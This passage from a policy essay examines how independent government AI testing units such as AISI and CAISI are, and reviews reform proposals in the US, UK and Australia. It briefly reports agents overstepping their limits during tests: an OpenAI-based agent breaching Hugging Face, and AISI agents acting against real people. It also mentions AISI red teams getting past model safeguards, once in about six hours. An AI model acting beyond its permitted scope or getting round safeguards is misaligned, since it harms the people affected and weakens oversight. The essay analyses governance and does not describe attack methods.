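These studies can't prove that the councils caused the improvement, because a government that already wants honest forecasts is more likely to set one up. Independent forecasters also make honest mistakes. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which took over the official forecasts in 2010, spent years predicting a recovery in productivity growth that did not happen. Still, the pattern appears in several samples, and the size of the bias varies with the government's motive. This is probably the best statistical evidence that official findings are less reliable when the people responsible for them have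 a stake in the result.

### Why AI warnings are harder to score

Nobody can score an AI unit's most important warnings in the same way. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% for each new frontier model, and another puts it at 0.1%. After 50 releases without a catastrophe, someone who began with equal confidence in the two experts should still give the more worried one a 39% chance of being right. Those 50 releases would barely help anyone choose between the two estimates.

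A successful warning also prevents the event that would have confirmed it. If AISI finds a flaw and the developer repairs it, no attack follows, and a sceptic can say the flaw never mattered. Finance ministries have a milder version of this problem when they change policy in response to a forecast.

Many warnings are also too vague to score. In a letter quoted in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, AISI warned the Prime Minister that AI could outrun human control. It gave no date or probability, so almost no outcome would show the warning to be wrong. The evidence may not support anything more precise. AISI also warned in the letter that signs of AI improving itself might appear only after the process had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*.

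Narrower claims are easier to test. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed ones in hacking. Later that month it tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average. Mythos, the best closed model three months earlier, had reached step 22 in April, so the result fits the estimate. If AISI keeps making claims like this, outsiders can build a record of its accuracy. That record would cover what models can do, but would be much less informative about how likely they are to cause harm.

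### Whether governments and companies use the findings

A finding that is correct and easy to check can still have no effect. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable offline. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic, and that Amazon's contact was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has no direct responsibility for testing AI. Transformer names seven officials who took part in the early discussions, none of whom worked at CAISI.

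CAISI's director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday. The unit may have had more effect on the decision to lift the controls, since Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had found the safeguards strong. But Transformer credits Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, with reopening talks. It also describes CAISI as only peripherally involved when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. An outsider who had read every CAISI report would have learned little about why the government blocked Anthropic's models and cleared OpenAI's.

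Companies seem to make more use of AISI than of CAISI, judging by the vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic credit to AISI but not to CAISI. The comparison is imperfect because developers choose whom to credit, and CAISI may report some of its findings in classified form. Companies have acted on CAISI's findings too, as when OpenAI quickly fixed ChatGPT Agent in 2025.

Even a finding that people believe may not delay a release. A peer told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Mythos and Fable before their launch, including one that could reveal how to make dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister did not dispute this, and replied that the government had advised companies on how to protect themselves, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*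 (2026). Anthropic may have fixed some of the flaws before the release. AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, so a developer that waited until AISI found none might never release anything.

AISI has more influence over its own government, judging by Burnham's use of its letter. But ministers' attention to a finding is weak evidence that it is sound, because ministers may pick the findings that suit their plans.

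### Whom the public trusts

Surveys suggest that people want someone other than the developers to test AI systems for safety, and that many would prefer that the government not do it alone. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, about seven in ten adults wanted independent experts to do the testing, about half chose the government, and fewer chose the companies. Respondents could pick more than one.

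British surveys have had similar results. In *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of more than 3,500 people by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. In a later Ada Lovelace Institute survey, more than four in five people worried that the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest when regulating AI.

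These surveys asked about governments and experts in general, and most respondents had probably never heard of AISI or CAISI. People who want "independent experts" might count AISI's researchers among them, or might not once they learned that the researchers work for the Cabinet Office.

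## Proposals for redesign

None of the main plans for changing these units had become law by early December 2026. Most are American, and any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January must start again under Democratic control. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that progress will still be difficult then, because President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

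| Plan | Main change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), US | Gives CAISI a statute, inside NIST | Cleared committee in June; no House vote by mid-September |
| Great American AI Act, US | Moves CAISI out of NIST but keeps it in Commerce | June draft, which its sponsors split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), US | New Commerce official licenses private auditors | Introduced in July; revised outline of 19 November |
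| MONITOR Act, US | No release of an advanced model without federal approval | New Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act, US | Puts government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft of 2 December |
| *Guardrails for Growth*, UK | Separate regulator that uses AISI's evidence | Committee recommendation, November |
| Human rights committee's AI bill, UK | One statutory body for all AI | Committee recommendation, September |
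| Australian AI Standards | Compulsory evaluation and a new regulator | Government plan of 10 November |
| Demis Hassabis's standards body, US | Industry-funded testing under federal oversight | Personal proposal, July |

### Writing CAISI into law

The most modest plan would establish CAISI in statute and change little else. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), as drafted in June, would have the commerce secretary set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST and appoint its director, who would have no fixed term. Developers would still submit models voluntarily. The centre could not make or enforce rules, and the law would lapse after five years.

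Some of the less prominent clauses matter more for independence. The director could publish any evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate", so the decision would legally belong to the director, not a White House official. Had that clause been law in June 2026, the reported order to stop publishing would have been harder to give, although a director without job security might have obeyed it anyway. The White House would also have to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy, whereas CAISI was missing from the early talks about blocking Mythos and Fable.

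Other clauses protect developers. CAISI could not publish information from a developer without the developer's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the developer. Developers would probably speak more freely under these rules. But they might argue that the consent requirement covers results CAISI obtained by testing a model they had lent it, and so block publication of bad results.

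The House Science Committee approved the bill on 25 June (AIP, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026) by 29 votes to 0 (House Science Committee). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, withdrew an amendment to raise the yearly authorisation from $20 million to $100 million, and another to let CAISI hire as many technical experts as it needs. The June text allows 15 on special pay terms. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, supported more money and said the figure should perhaps be higher than the amendments proposed (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*).

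*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill had still not reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte hoped to combine it with other bills for a vote in December. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that, if the bill passed, CAISI could do much the same as it does now, "but maybe a little bit better". That seems right. The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish without much reducing its speed or influence, but the commerce secretary could still replace the director, and developers could still decline to work with it.

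### Moving the unit

A statute that keeps CAISI in NIST also keeps it in the Commerce Department, which helps AI companies find customers. The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan drafted, would have moved CAISI out of NIST but not out of the department. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, the draft places CAISI directly within the department and gives it $100 million a year until 2029 and the power to charge fees to auditors and large developers. The extra money would pay for many more tests. But the commerce secretary would still choose the director, so the move would remove a layer of management without making CAISI more independent of politicians.

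When the sponsors split the draft, they moved its rules for frontier developers into the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), that bill would give the main powers to a new under secretary for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. Most under secretaries need Senate approval.

Some legislators have considered moving the unit from Commerce to another department, Transformer reported, naming Energy, State and War (the renamed Defense Department). Energy is the most plausible because it has national security expertise and supercomputers. A 2025 bill by senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put a compulsory testing programme there, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. But Energy also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies,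 and the War Department buys their models and has been in a dispute with Anthropic over how it may use them. A move would therefore replace one conflict of interest with another. The AI Security and Innovation Act would not settle the matter either, because it would allow but not require the commerce secretary to study a move, and the study would compare locations within the Commerce Department.

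Contracting the work to an outside organisation could create more distance from the government than moving the unit within it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre that an outside organisation would run, as Caltech runs NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The centre could pay more than the civil service, where salaries are usually capped at about half of what AI companies often pay new PhDs. The proposal cites experts who think such laboratories work best when the sponsor sets the objectives and the scientists choose the projects. However, recent centres took about 18 months to set up, and a comparable one for software engineering spends about $130 million a year. The Commerce Department could also decline to renew the contract.

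### A separate regulator

Two British parliamentary committees have asked for a regulator, but they disagree about whether it should do everything itself. Liam Byrne's Commons committee wants one that is separate from AISI. The Society for Computers & Law reports that this regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service. AISI would remain a technical body, so its staff could still discuss weaknesses with a developer's engineers without being responsible for fining the company. However, a new regulator would not by itself change who appoints AISI's directors, sets its budget or clears its reports.

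The Joint Committee on Human Rights prefers a single independent body that would set codes of practice, monitor harms and punish offenders. This would be simpler for a member of the public with a complaint, and the regulator would not have to wait for another organisation's evidence. But a body that writes the rules, measures the results and enforces them has some incentive to conclude that its rules work. The single body would also cover every use of AI, so frontier testing would compete for staff with work such as overseeing automated decisions about individuals. Neither committee can bind the government.

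Australia's government plans to require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation and report incidents promptly, and a new regulator would enforce both duties, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). A parliamentary committee then recommended more money for Australia's AI Safety Institute, and a standing parliamentary committee on AI that would give the institute a permanent audience outside its department. It also suggested that developers who train their models abroad could meet the requirements through the international network of institutes. Australia would then rely on units such as AISI and CAISI, so any weakness in their independence would also affect its own oversight.

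Ireland has debated whether its enterprise ministry should house the National AI Office, the country's contact point for the EU's AI Act. The government planned to put the office in the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and other witnesses questioned its independence. In December 2025 a parliamentary committee recommended safeguards rather than a different department, Mondaq reports. It wanted the office to have enough independence, expertise and money to avoid conflicts between the state's support for industry, its own use of AI and its enforcement of the rules. The committee was more specific about the nine bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act, recommending ring-fenced funding for them over several years. The AI Office could also benefit from this protection, since the enterprise department has more reason to cut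 its budget than those of the nine bodies.

### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on access. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Targeted News Service carried their announcement of a full draft on 2 December.

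*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a proposal for public employees to work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. Testing before internal use would address AISI's complaint that companies use their strongest models for months before any release. CAISI could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, but this would leave the decision to a politician whose department promotes the industry.

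Most of the measures would start only after 18 months. At the pace AISI estimated in February, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow at least twelvefold before the evaluators arrived.

Evaluators who spend every day in a company may also come to see things its way. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision of banks. His 2009 report found the staff too deferential, and quoted one employee as saying of colleagues stationed in banks, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." American law now bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank for a year after they stop examining it, and regulators rotate them between banks. Rotating AI evaluators would be harder because there are only about five frontier developers, and the evaluators would carry one company's secrets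 to its rivals.

### Private auditors and the FINRA model

The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would leave most testing to private organisations under government supervision. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) argues that such organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) doubts that this holds in an industry with so few developers. It suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent than a market of auditors that does not yet exist. But it warns that if developers may release a model whenever CAISI misses a deadline, the strength of a testing requirement will depend on whether CAISI has enough staff to finish on time.

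Besides relying on auditors, the FRONTIER Act as introduced would let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trahan's revision would also let states keep stricter laws, though Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted on 26 November that the revision's full text had not appeared.

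The weak point of the Great American AI Act draft is that each large developer would hire its own auditor, as polluting plants in Gujarat did under the old system. CAISI could revoke the licence of an auditor that was not independent, but the same threat did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Even then, an evaluator who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Congress could remove much of that reason by having CAISI assign auditors at random. Meanwhile, the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, Hashim and colleagues report.

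Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposes giving the work to a single industry-funded organisation. Claims Journal (2026) describes a board of independent technical experts who would review models under federal oversight and develop tests with government agencies and national laboratories. Hassabis compared it to FINRA, the private non-profit body that regulates American brokerage firms. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public must join FINRA and pay its fees. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and fines them, while a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves the rules and hears appeals.

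An AI body funded by industry, as FINRA is, could afford the staff and computing power that CAISI lacks, and a president could not cut its budget. But FINRA has a less reassuring record of acting against its members. In 2009 its own review committee found that FINRA had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005 that the financier Allen Stanford's certificates of deposit might be a fraud, but had not investigated whether they were. The fraud, worth about $7 billion, collapsed in 2009. The SEC had also missed it for years, so industry funding is at most part of the explanation.

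FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and few of them could hurt it by withholding their fees. If five developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, each would supply a fifth of its budget. The fees would therefore have to be compulsory, and Congress would have to keep the companies from choosing the board. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) raised a similar concern about a White House plan for executives and officials to design a review together. It argued that a process designed with the companies under review could not be independent enough.

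A private body would also be exposed to politics. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA, the private regulator of brokerage firms, probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. A similar body for AI would likewise need a government agency to review its most severe penalties.

### An investigator without enforcement powers

In 2017, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a "National Algorithms Safety Board" similar to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates American air accidents and serious accidents in other forms of transport, but it cannot fine anybody or ground an aircraft. Congress separated it from the Transportation Department in 1975 because its investigations often had to examine that department's decisions.

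The NTSB lacks enforcement powers, but its powers of inquiry make up for this. Its investigators can enter an accident site, take wreckage for testing and subpoena records. Manufacturers and airlines help establish the facts, because they know the machines best, but the board does the analysis without them. Courts cannot admit its reports as evidence in a claim for damages, so companies have less reason to fight over the wording. When the board makes a recommendation to the transportation secretary, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days.

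Recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can work quickly. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near a Washington airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found more than 15,000 cases of aircraft passing too close to helicopters near the airport in a little over three years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already held the data but had not acted on it. In March the board asked the FAA to restrict the helicopter route permanently, and the FAA did so within days. Other recommendations have taken decades. The board began calling for automatic train braking around 1970, but Congress did not require it until 2008, after a collision near Los Angeles had killed 25 people.

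AI now produces incidents that an outside investigator with subpoena power could examine. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. AISI's agents acted against real people the same month. In both cases the first public account came from the organisation that had run the test. An outside investigator could have checked those accounts, and a legal duty to report incidents would help it learn of others. Because it would investigate only after the harm, it would complement testing before release but could not replace it.

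### Distance or influence

These plans differ mainly in how close they would put the assessors to people with power. A unit at a distance is harder to silence, but one close to ministers hears about decisions earlier and has a better chance of changing them. According to Transformer, AISI feeds its work into regulation and cooperates with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A separate AISI might lose some of that cooperation, along with access to intelligence about how attackers use AI.

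A danger leads to action only if the unit finds it, reports it plainly and persuades somebody to act. Suppose a unit close to ministers finds 80% of dangers, reports 70% of those plainly and gets action on 60% of its plain reports. It would then get action on 34% of all dangers. A distant unit with less access to intelligence might find 70%, report 95% of those plainly and get action on 40% of its plain reports, or 27% of all dangers. On these invented numbers the close unit does more good, even though it softens or drops 30% of its findings. But if a regulator had to answer each finding in public, and this led to action on 60% of the distant unit's plain reports, that unit would get action on 40% of all dangers.

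In *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), the US National Research Council considered whether the health risks of chemicals should be estimated by separate organisations instead of the agencies that regulate them. It advised against separation because scientists and regulators need to talk to each other throughout the work, but it wanted agencies to distinguish clearly between the scientific estimate and the regulatory decision.

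The EU made the opposite choice after BSE. Since 2002 the European Food Safety Authority has assessed risks and published its opinions, while the Commission and national governments decide what to do. In January 2013 the authority reported that three common insecticides endangered bees. Governments did not reach the majority needed to approve or reject restrictions, and the Commission restricted the products that year. Governments could not keep the published finding out of the debate, although the scientists did not control the decision. The authority's distance from politicians has not made it independent of companies, because it relies heavily on studies that manufacturers submit.

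### The Commons committee's division of labour

Byrne's committee proposes an arrangement close to the European one, with an enforcer added. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. According to SCL, the committee also wants the public to know who sets each limit, on what evidence, and how a company can challenge it.

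Suppose ministers had ruled in 2026 that no company could release a model if experts could get past its safeguards in under ten hours. AISI's red team got past OpenAI's safeguards in about six hours, so AISI would have reported a breach and the regulator would have had to stop the release. Given AISI's record, other developers' models might well have failed too. Ministers would then have had to block much of the industry or publicly accept a weaker limit. At present they can avoid that choice, which is a good argument for the plan but also a reason ministers may not want it.

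The example also shows that science and policy are hard to keep apart. "Ten hours" means little until somebody decides which experts try, what tools they use and what counts as success. AISI would make those decisions, so it would partly set the limit. Ministers who disliked the result could press AISI to alter the method without changing the limit itself.

That pressure is a particular risk while AISI is part of the Cabinet Office, because the ministers who set the limits would also control the body that reports breaches. The government could reduce the risk without moving AISI by passing a law that requires AISI to send its results to the regulator and to ministers at the same time, and to publish its test methods before using them. AISI's directors could still brief the Prime Minister privately.

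British monetary policy offers a precedent for the role of ministers. Since 1998 the government has set the inflation target and the Bank of England has chosen the interest rate needed to meet it. The Treasury can overrule the Bank in extreme circumstances, but only through an order that lapses unless Parliament approves it. An AI law could let ministers overrule the regulator in the same way, so that they would have to defend the decision in public.

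The regulator must also be able to use what AISI learns. The American AI Security and Innovation Act would bar regulators from using anything a company had shared with CAISI. Australia's parliamentary committee suggests a narrower protection for some compulsory incident reports. Regulators could not base penalties on the report itself, but they could investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found. A British law could protect developers' disclosures to AISI in a similar way, while letting the regulator use AISI's own test results.

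Dividing the work among three bodies takes time, and a dangerous model can spread within hours if its developer releases it for download. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, and the AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would give similar powers to the Homeland Security Department. One politician can use such powers alone, which makes them fast but also easy to misuse against a company that has fallen out of favour. If a halt expired after two weeks unless the regulator confirmed it on published evidence, that danger would be limited and the release could still be stopped in time.
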